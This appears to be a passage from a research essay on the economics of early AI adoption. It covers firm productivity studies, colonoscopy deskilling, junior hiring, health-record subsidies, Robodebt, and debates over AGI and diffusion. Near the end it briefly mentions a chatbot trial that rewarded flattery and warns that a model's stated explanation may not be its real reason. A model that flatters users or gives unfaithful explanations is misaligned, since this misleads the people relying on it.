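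A hospital that subscribes to an AI scribe may employ nobody with AI skills, so this measure of investment could miss it completely. In a separate review, Babina (2026) warns that datasets on firms' AI measure different things, such as building AI in-house or buying it, and can lead to different conclusions. Most of the 2018–2024 period also came before ChatGPT. The results are therefore better evidence for employing people who can rebuild a firm's systems than for buying today's models early.

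### What executives report

Firms that mostly buy AI report smaller gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives, mostly at the end of 2025, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 per cent that year. *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports that the executives' separate answers about how AI had changed their revenue and number of employees implied a gain of only about 0.6 per cent.

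The economists think the gap probably reflects a delay. AI may already have improved the work without yet bringing in more money, much as the J-curve predicts. Executives who approved the spending may also have judged it too generously. One survey can't distinguish these explanations, but later ones could. If the cause is a delay, revenue should eventually catch up with the gains executives report. They expected the gain implied by revenue and staffing to reach about 1.8 per cent in 2026.

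The survey by Yotzov and colleagues in four countries also found small effects so far, with larger ones expected soon. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of very large firms scaling up AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. The gains may still have grown, because a firm counts the same in that share whether it reports a small effect or a large one.

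MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads. Something other than writing code must have held the programmers back, perhaps testing the software or finding people who wanted it. Similarly, a hospital that adopted AI early to help doctors finish their notes sooner would gain little until it had free rooms in which they could see more patients.

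### What companies say and what they spend

Two studies follow firms past the release of ChatGPT, and each identifies AI adopters in an unusual way. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to search listed companies' earnings calls with investors for statements that they were using, testing or investing in AI. A company counted as an adopter once it had reported this in two consecutive quarters. The model's classifications matched those of human readers on 87 per cent of 500 test sentences.

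Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never qualified as adopters. Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue per employee grew by about 1.4 percentage points a year less than that of their matches. Afterwards it grew by about 1.6 points more, though the evidence for this improvement was marginal. Adopters' employment growth also slowed, so the improvement may have come from hiring fewer people rather than selling more.

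The comparison is between companies that talk about using AI and companies that don't, so a company that used AI heavily but never mentioned it would count as a non-adopter. A company that tells investors about AI may also be planning a restructuring, and matching firms on their financial accounts can't remove that difference.

Spending records avoid relying on firms' own accounts of their AI use, which may be exaggerated. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) studied 21,559 American firms using payments recorded by Ramp, a company card and bill payment provider, and staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiled from online profiles. They counted firms as adopters if they spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The third of adopters with the highest initial spending per employee had about 10 per cent more staff over the first two years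 than similar firms that hadn't yet adopted. They found no clear change among the other adopters.

Ramp sells its services to the firms in this study and employs two of the three authors, so it has an interest in showing that firms that spend more on software do well. Its customers are also likely to be more technical than the average American firm. A more basic problem is that the study measures headcount rather than productivity. A start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to AI tools and hire ten people in the same month without either decision causing the other.

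The adopters in the study were already larger and faster-growing before they adopted, so the researchers compared them with firms that would adopt later. When they used firms that never adopted instead, the apparent gains were bigger. But firms that adopt this year may still differ from firms that adopt next year, since a growing firm has more reason to buy tools now.

### Whether latecomers catch up

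These studies can't show whether an early lead lasts. Kharazian and colleagues compare early adopters with later ones only until the later ones adopt, so the comparison ends just when those firms would start to catch up. A firm's 10 per cent lead after two years is therefore a lead over firms that haven't yet adopted AI.

Rice and Guerrini's later period mixes firms that started late with earlier ones, so the improvement after ChatGPT has two possible explanations. Companies that adopted in 2020 could have been benefiting after a delay, which would put them ahead. This is closer to Rice and Guerrini's interpretation. It could also be that companies that adopted in 2023 got much better AI and avoided the dip, in which case the early adopters would have gone through it without gaining a lead.

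There are hints that late adopters can catch up. According to Babina's summary, the gains from AI were especially large at firms that began with less organisation capital. Those firms had more to improve, and if the pattern continues, it should narrow the gap between them and better-organised firms. But they didn't necessarily adopt AI later, so this doesn't settle whether late adopters can catch up.

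Latecomers can also buy much of what early adopters have. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, subscriptions, services and training made up 65 per cent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 per cent at large ones. A competitor can rent the same model later, probably in a better version, so an early subscription gives little lasting advantage by itself. But the competitor can't rent knowledge of its own operations, which is the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described.

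Some of that knowledge spreads between sites. McElheran and colleagues found that plants had about 40 per cent higher labour productivity when other plants in the same firm used one standard deviation more AI. They used the same survey question as an instrument, so the size of this effect is as doubtful as the size of the losses. Still, the result suggests that one plant can bear the losses from mistakes while the firm's other plants benefit. Rival firms are unlikely to share what they learn as freely, but a hospital group could get some of the same advantage by starting in one hospital.

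In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon developed a theory of why latecomers sometimes overtake the leading economy. Suppose a worker in the leading country earns 20 a day and, thanks to long experience, makes 20 units with the old technology. A worker in a poorer country earns 10 and makes 10. A new technology lets either of them make 12 units at first and 40 after years of practice.

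Switching would raise the labour cost per unit from 1 to 1.67 in the leading country but lower it from 1 to 0.83 in the poorer country. The poorer country therefore switches, gains experience and ends up with workers who make twice as much as the former leader's. No single firm in the leading country wants to bear the early losses, because the experience it gained would spread to its domestic competitors.

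The theory works only if experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one, and if the new one is at first worse than the old one in experienced hands. An early adopter of AI is usually in a better position than the leading country, because the next model tends to improve on the last from the first day and a supplier can often swap it in. The theory better fits old factories that ran well without AI, because their skills made the change more expensive for them than for a young firm with no routines to lose. An early adopter of AI would face a similar risk if it had spent years building software around one model and had to start again to use the next.

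In the French cotton industry, newcomers gained from pioneers' mistakes. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, by Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, compares mills around 1800 with mills around 1840. Mechanical spinning had forced owners to move work from people's homes into factories, which hardly anyone knew how to organise. The early mills varied enormously, and many were very unproductive. Over the following decades, new entrants adopted better ways of organising the work, and the worst mills disappeared. Their disappearance accounted for most of the industry's productivity growth. The same was not true of metalworking and paper-making, which didn't need to reorganise in this way.

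Owners who entered the industry late could copy a layout that worked, and many pioneers didn't last long enough to do so. Early adopters of AI could suffer the same fate if the hard part is organisation and others can see the solution. But the process took decades in the mills, and late entrants had a good layout to copy only because earlier owners had built bad ones.

### Drawing lots for an early start

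Researchers could separate learning from selection by letting chance decide who starts first. Suppose 40 clinics all want an AI scribe. The hospital group that owns them draws lots, gives the scribe to 20 clinics now and makes the other 20 wait two years. Both groups contain the same mix of good managers and keen doctors, so those can't explain a difference between them. With invented figures, the minutes of paperwork per patient might look like this:

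| When measured | Clinics that started at once | Clinics that started after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts | 16 | 16 |
| After two years, just before the late start | 10 | 15 |
| One month after the late start | 10 | 12 |
| Two years after the late start | 9 | 9 |

Just before the late clinics start, the early clinics are 5 minutes ahead. A month later, both groups have the same model and the gap is 2 minutes, so 3 of the 5 minutes came from having the scribe and 2 from practice. After two more years the lead is gone, but the early clinics have still gained because they saved time on every patient while the others waited. If the last row had shown 9 and 11, the late clinics would not have caught up.

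The group would have to keep counting clinics that gave up the scribe or closed, or it would repeat the problem of looking only at survivors. It should also make sure the supplier changes the model at least once during the trial, to test whether what the clinics learn carries over to the new model. The waiting clinics could learn from the early ones, which would shrink the lead. This may also happen in practice, but comparing the results with those of a second hospital group that had no contact with the first would show how much the late clinics gained from the early ones.

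A large organisation often can't install a system everywhere at once, so choosing the order by lottery need not delay anyone much. A lottery is harder to imagine for a records system that takes ten years to replace, and no government will use one to decide which industries may use AI. For those decisions, the most useful step would be to keep tracking firms after they adopt AI. Ramp and Revelio's records already include the late starters' first month of spending. Researchers could compare firms that started in 2023 with firms that started in 2025, first at the same number of months after adoption and then on the same date, including firms that have since closed. They still couldn't be sure why one group did better, but they would know whether the gap was closing.

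## Can the damage of early use be undone?

An organisation that adopts AI too early can usually cancel the subscription but may not be able to repair the damage. The formal case for slow adoption depends on this difference, but Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume how often a sector could switch back. There is some evidence on four kinds of damage: lost skills, fewer entry-level jobs, software that is hard to replace, and wrong decisions by governments.

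### Doctors who stop seeing what the AI would have seen

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots. These systems do only one job, unlike general-purpose models, but some of the best evidence on whether experienced people lose skill comes from their use.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. It was active on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). On days without AI in the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 19 doctors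 averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients seen afterwards were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that the season, other changes in the mix of patients or a longer trend could explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

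Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting if AI helps doctors find more adenomas than the loss causes them to miss. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain and the Polish loss both applied in one clinic, doctors would find adenomas in 36.5 per cent of patients when they used AI and 22.4 per cent when they didn't. The clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall than before it bought the system if it used AI for more than about 43 per cent of them. But patients who came on a day when the system was off would fare worse than before the clinic bought it. Another danger, raised in an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, is that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

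*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since tested what happens when the AI is taken away. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
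|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors lost skill only temporarily, because when the researchers measured their work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

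That would be good news, but the trial was too small to confirm it. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last period. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI held up, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve with practice over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

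### Skills that never form

Someone who has lost a skill may get it back with practice, but a beginner who used AI from the start may never have learned it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this by giving 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half worked without AI as a control group, and the others had an assistant that could write the correct code whenever they asked.

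Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, people who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant.

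| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then left the rest to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
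| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged 33 per cent. These people chose how to use the assistant, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, so the results don't establish that companies need only teach staff to ask better questions. A trial that assigned people to each approach would show how much the approach itself matters.

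A later experiment points the same way, though it isn't a replication. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computing students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent's users produced better code faster but scored much lower on questions about it. When all the students then had to extend their own code without the agent, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared. Beginners with the agent wrote code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it. Students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

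Both experiments lasted a single session. A programmer who did badly on the Trio quiz could read the manual the next day, and neither study measured the effects of working this way for a year. AI also may not always stop beginners from learning. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill, though the trial was too small to rule one out. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later.

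The difference may be that the colonoscopy software flags something for the doctor to examine, while a coding agent does the whole job. An AI scribe is more like the agent. A hospital worried about this could have junior doctors write some notes themselves before seeing the scribe's draft, and compare the two. This would use up some of the time the scribe saves.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners can't learn from work they aren't hired to do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the payroll records of millions of American workers to follow employment from before ChatGPT's release to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The shortfall is therefore

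1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19,

or 19 per cent. It was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. This makes AI a plausible cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive and don't prove it.

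One rival explanation is remote work, which may make young people less attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same measure of remote work to their payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from about 18 to 15 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the two studies disagree mainly because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

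Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, cutting the gap to about 9 points. One possible explanation is that something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. Another is that AI is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The payroll records, which cover mostly larger firms, may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in those records but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero.

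Other evidence adds to this doubt. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young Americans both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Employ America, a research organisation, points out that graduates were losing ground to other workers before many firms used AI. In September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. Neither finding rules out an effect in particular occupations, because some young workers can lose jobs in customer service while others find work in construction.

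At individual firms, heavy use of AI can coincide with more hiring. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that, in the Ramp and Revelio Labs study, entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent over two years at the firms that spent most on AI. As with the study's other results, AI may not have caused the growth, and these firms could also be taking business from firms that are cutting back.

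### Why a missing cohort is hard to replace

If employers changed their minds, they could start hiring young people again within months, but they couldn't quickly replace the experienced workers that the missed years of hiring would have produced. Suppose a profession normally takes on 100 trainees a year, and half are still there after ten years. If it takes on only 80 a year for four years, it will eventually be 40 experienced people short. Employers might not notice the shortage until ten years after the first cut, and anyone they hired in response would need another ten years to gain the same experience.

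A larger intake later also needs more supervision, which the missing people would have provided. Employers could fill some of the gap by recruiting from neighbouring professions, asking older staff to retire later, or using AI to train people faster. But a profession with long compulsory training, such as medicine, can't rely much on any of these.

The young people who miss out have a better chance of recovering. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in recessions started on about 9 per cent less pay but caught up within about ten years. But employers want beginners again once a recession ends, and the same recovery may not happen if AI has permanently replaced the work beginners used to do.

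Whether losing this cohort would hurt the rest of the economy depends on what AI can do in ten years. If it can do the senior jobs too, the shortage won't matter much to employers, but if it stalls, they will need people whose judgement comes from long practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers have done well in occupations that depend on this kind of knowledge. A firm that stops training people is therefore betting on further progress in AI. It may also be betting that its competitors will keep training people it can hire later, which can't work if every firm stops training.

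### Paying hospitals to computerise

The US government has already paid to spread an immature technology quickly through medicine. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, it gave hospitals and doctors more than $35 billion to adopt electronic health records, and later cut Medicare payments to those that hadn't. According to federal figures, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9 per cent in 2008 to 84 per cent in 2015.

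The payments clearly sped up adoption. Adler-Milstein and Jha reported in 2017 that adoption had risen by about 14 percentage points a year at hospitals that qualified for payments, but by only about 3 points at those that didn't. Before the Act, it had risen by about 3 points a year in the first group and almost zero in the second. So the payments seem to have added about 8 points a year.

Patients probably gained too. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found in 2018 that hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates at first, but that these fell as the systems matured. This was another observational study, but its results fit the J-curve. Hospitals that waited for better software would have missed some of the later gains.

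The damage went well beyond the money spent on subsidies, and includes much of the paperwork that AI scribes are now meant to relieve. The rush also rewarded software that met the government's requirements on paper. In 2017 the supplier eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on certification. Prosecutors alleged that it had programmed in only the 16 drug codes that the test used, instead of the full required set. Many hospitals found that their new systems couldn't easily exchange records with anyone else's. Congress didn't ban suppliers from deliberately blocking exchange until 2016, after most hospitals had already bought their systems.

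Some hospitals replaced their systems. The Mayo Clinic moved from three older ones to Epic's by 2018, at a reported cost of about $1.5 billion. Others had to reconsider when their supplier left the business. McKesson sold its hospital records division to Allscripts in 2017, and Allscripts sold its own in 2022. Lock-in was therefore not permanent, but escaping it was expensive and often meant moving to an even larger supplier. If a hospital now finds Epic's built-in scribe the easiest to buy, that is partly because of decisions made in those years.

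A hospital can replace an AI model much more easily than a records system if it keeps its own data and tests. Governments that pay for adoption by a deadline run a greater risk, because buyers will then choose whatever qualifies. HITECH would probably have caused less trouble if it had required suppliers to exchange records before paying anyone to buy their software.

### Debts that people didn't owe

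The Australian and Dutch governments have both done serious harm with automated decisions about benefits, though neither used a general-purpose model. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a simple formula, and the Dutch tax authority combined a narrow risk-scoring system with harsh rules and human decisions.

Robodebt began in 2015 and was automated in 2016. It compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, it spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and many claimants had worked for only part of the year.

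Suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200. Someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. They then lose their job and correctly receive 600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Their average income over the year is 1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle them to only 200. The formula therefore says they owe 400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,200 dollars, when they owe nothing. (The rates are invented, but the mistake is the one the scheme made.)

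A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the law didn't allow this kind of averaging. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. The government cancelled the debts, repaid what it had collected and added A$112 million in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. But the commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for money under the scheme.

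The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing document. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that this had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament, the courts, ministers and officials. The government resigned the next month. The data protection authority separately found that tax officials had discriminated by using applicants' nationality, including in the system that selected applications for closer checks.

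The Dutch government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, which could cover a debt but not undo years of poverty. Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,000 children of affected parents had been taken into care, though it couldn't determine how many of those removals the debts had caused.

Much of this could happen again with newer AI. Automation let Australia repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and people had to prove their innocence with payslips they might no longer have. Officials carried on despite warnings. A more accurate model wouldn't fix any of that. In the Dutch case, parents would still have owed thousands of euros for a trivial error even if the choice of whom to check had been perfectly fair.

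Robodebt's technical faults carry over less well. A general-purpose model might detect from a claimant's letter that they had been out of work for six months, which a formula for averaging income never could. But Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so once the government admitted it, officials could find the victims and recalculate their debts. A general-purpose model can give different answers in similar cases, and its explanation may not be the real reason for its decision. An agency that used one would need to record the documents, model version and answer in each case, or it might not know whom to repay.

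### What lasts, and what a pilot would have found

The table ranks these harms from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a judgement, and the evidence for the first row is particularly thin.

| Harm | How far it can be undone | Would a small pilot reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff lose skill | Probably within months, if they practise without AI | Only if the loss is large |
| An organisation can't easily leave its software | Yes, but it can cost years and a great deal of money | Partly, if the pilot includes moving the data out |
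| Beginners don't learn the job | Usually, with retraining, but more slowly the longer it goes on | Yes, if it tests them without AI |
| A profession misses a cohort of trainees | Only over about a decade | No |
| A government wrongly takes people's money | The money can be repaid, but deaths and broken families can't be undone | Yes, if someone checks the decisions |

Small pilots often miss modest losses of skill. A clinic would need roughly 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. Shen and Tamkin needed only 52 people because they tested their skills directly. No pilot can detect the missing cohort, since each employer sees only its own few vacancies.

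Robodebt, the worst harm in the table, was also among the easiest to find. An official who compared 100 of its calculations with people's actual payslips would have seen the fault within days. The department ran small trials before the full launch, but that wasn't enough. They needed to check whether the debts were real, much as OpenAI's trial of its flattering chatbot needed to measure something other than whether users liked it.

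A hospital could do this with its scribe fairly cheaply. It could compare 100 drafts with recordings of the visits, ask junior doctors to write ten notes unaided every few months, and have the supplier export a week's records before it signs a long contract. It can't learn from these checks how many experienced doctors the country will have in 2036, because that also depends on how many junior doctors other hospitals train. Whoever pays for the training would need to address that question.

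## Will AGI need the groundwork?

AGI may not need the same groundwork as today's models, though much of the case for starting early assumes it will. If an AI could join a hospital as a new employee does, reading the records as they are and using the software already there, the hospital could skip years of preparation. People who doubt this think the preparation is slow for reasons that have little to do with how clever the AI is.

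### The remote employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He compared GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, to a clever new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and hadn't read the company's documents or met anyone. He expected developers to remove three limits. A model would take in as much about the company as a new employee does in a month. It would work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. It would use a computer as people do, joining video calls, sending messages and opening the company's programs.

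Aschenbrenner called the result a "drop-in remote worker". Companies already know how to work with remote staff, so they would have little to build. Earlier models need what he called "tons of schlep", or tedious work, to change workflows and connect systems. He thought models that don't need this work could plausibly arrive before companies finish it. For example, a hospital that began a four-year integration in 2025 would finish in 2029, two years after he expected AGI.

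Developers have since overcome much of what Aschenbrenner listed as limitations. GPT-6 Astra can use a computer fairly well, and OpenAI has a model that can work alone for very long periods. AI adoption by American firms has still risen only gradually. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he had a more reliable worker in mind, but integration evidently still takes work even when a model can use a computer well. OpenAI also had to do new groundwork for its long-running model, by building a monitor for it.

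Aschenbrenner also made exceptions for robotics, which he thought might take longer, and for medicine and law, where he thought regulation or society's choices could easily slow the use of AI. His test for AGI was whether a system could fully do the work of an AI researcher, because he expected automated researchers to solve the remaining problems quickly. His argument therefore applies much better to a software company than to a hospital.

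### Whether slow diffusion is an excuse

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a similar argument to Dario Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion whenever a model can't do something. He said employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring people is a lot of trouble, and an AI should be easier to take on. It can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its copies, and an employer can hire more copies of a model it has already vetted. If companies still prefer people, it's probably because the models aren't good enough.

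Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Any developer can install it easily, but individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company has to satisfy its lawyers and its security and compliance staff. Its leaders then have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. All these customers can buy the same model, so its general quality can't explain the delay. (It may be less useful on a large company's old and complicated code, which would give Patel part of the point.)

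Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This growth shows that customers are buying quickly, but it is weak evidence of how far they have reorganised their work.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an obvious reason to blame its customers' procedures, but Amodei also acts on this view when he spends the company's money. He thought there was about an even chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. He was less sure how soon it would earn trillions of dollars, which could take another one or two years or, less likely, five. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and received $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He therefore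 orders less computing power than his technical forecast alone would justify.

Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei said that current models were clearly not AGI, so their views were closer than the argument suggests. They differed more over learning on the job. Patel still pays people for tasks that involve only text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. A model might do this at a seven-out-of-ten level, but he can't coach it over six months as he would a human editor. Amodei answered that programming agents get by without learning on the job because they read the whole codebase. Patel thought code was a special case, since few other jobs leave such a complete written record.

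Patel's point gives organisations a reason to write down how they work. If a hospital records why it handles certain referrals differently, later models can read those records much as they read a codebase. An AI that could learn by asking the nurses, as a new doctor does, would need the records less. Patel finds this ability missing in today's models, and an AI that had it would make much of the groundwork unnecessary.

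### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from adoption and diffusion. Better models can arrive every few months, but people and institutions take longer to change their habits, rules and organisation.

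Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in some cases it was "predicting" what the doctor already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that developers often find such faults only in real use.

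In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argued that no level of capability would by itself bring sudden economic effects. In November 2025, they published a joint article with their best-known opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2027. The two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

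The history they rely on is a limited guide because an AGI could do at least some of the work of redesigning factories, retraining foremen and writing to insurers, which electric motors could not do. Their argument is also weaker where people can start using AI without anyone's permission, as more than a billion ChatGPT users have.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to estimate how much the slowest steps matter, using a growth model in which some tasks are hard to automate and hold back everything that depends on them (reported in Beraja and Talamàs, 2026, *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*). Even though AI rapidly improves most other tasks in the model, output is only about 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been if growth had continued at a constant rate, and about 19 per cent higher by 2060. That result depends on some necessary tasks staying hard to automate for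 a long time, which Aschenbrenner denies will happen for work that people can do remotely.

### What AGI would need from other people

Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out how much groundwork society has already done for human employees. A new doctor arrives with a licence, insurance, references and a personal duty to patients, and the courts know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Even a brilliant AI would have none of these. The table separates what a very capable AI could probably do for a hospital from what other people would still have to provide. This division is a judgement, since nobody has such a system to test.

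| Groundwork | What the AI could do | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting software | Nearly all of it | Permission to enter the systems |
| Cleaning up records | Most of it | Facts that nobody wrote down |
| Redesigning work | Propose and test new processes | Staff who agree to change |
| Legal authority | Draft the application | A decision by a legislature or regulator |
| Liability | Compare the options | Insurers and suppliers who accept the risk |
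| Trust | Supply evidence | Independent checks and a record of results |
| Equipment | Design and order it | Factories, builders and electricity |

Some of these steps can't go much faster no matter how capable the AI is. A study of whether patients are still healthy after five years takes five years. Amodei gave the example of Covid vaccines, which took a year and a half to reach everyone even though governments were in a hurry. Polio vaccines have existed for decades, but health workers are still trying to get them to the most remote places.

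Suppose a hospital needs ten years to replace its records system. Seven of those years go on programming, moving data and redesigning forms, and the other three on approvals, training and switching over one ward at a time. If an AI did the first part ten times as fast, the project would take

7 / 10 + 3 = 3.7 years.

On these invented figures, a hospital that starts now may spend seven years on work that an AI could later do in months. But even an infinitely fast AI would need three years to deliver a working system, so a hospital that waits and prepares nothing will still be at least three years from having one when AGI arrives.

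The hospital should start with whatever the AI couldn't speed up, as far as that can be done in advance. It can agree on who may approve an automated decision and settle with its insurer what evidence the insurer would want, though it can't train nurses on software that doesn't exist. It should also start its log of clinicians' corrections early, because an AI could tidy up messy records later but couldn't recover corrections that nobody kept.

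### Whether latecomers would learn faster

Better AI might also shorten the part of the groundwork that consists of learning. Organisations usually get better with age as they build up know-how. Beraja and Talamàs ask how much output would rise if a technology such as AI let them learn the same things sooner. In their thought experiment, young businesses are immediately as productive as they would be when mature, and founders can tell in advance which businesses would fail early, so they start better ones instead. Output then rises by a factor of

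(y × ℓ)^(1 − ν).

Here y is the size of mature workplaces relative to the average one, and ℓ is how long they last relative to the average one. The number ν is the percentage by which a business's output rises when its workforce grows by 1 per cent. Economists usually put it at about 0.75.

American workplaces more than 46 years old are 2.69 times as large as average and have seven times the expected lifespan. The factor is therefore (2.69 × 7)^0.25, or 2.08, which would double the economy's output. Output would rise by about 9 per cent if AI sped up only the first two years of learning, and by about 24 per cent if it sped up the first six.

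Most of the gain comes from businesses surviving longer, which increases their number. If a shortage of managers kept the number of businesses fixed, the formula would guarantee only the gain from higher productivity, about 28 per cent instead of 108 for the full 46 years and about 5 per cent instead of 24 for the first six. The figures estimate the gain from perfect acceleration, not what AI has achieved. Beraja and Talamàs cite a study of customer-support staff as evidence that AI can pass on know-how. In it, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent on average and by much more among novices.

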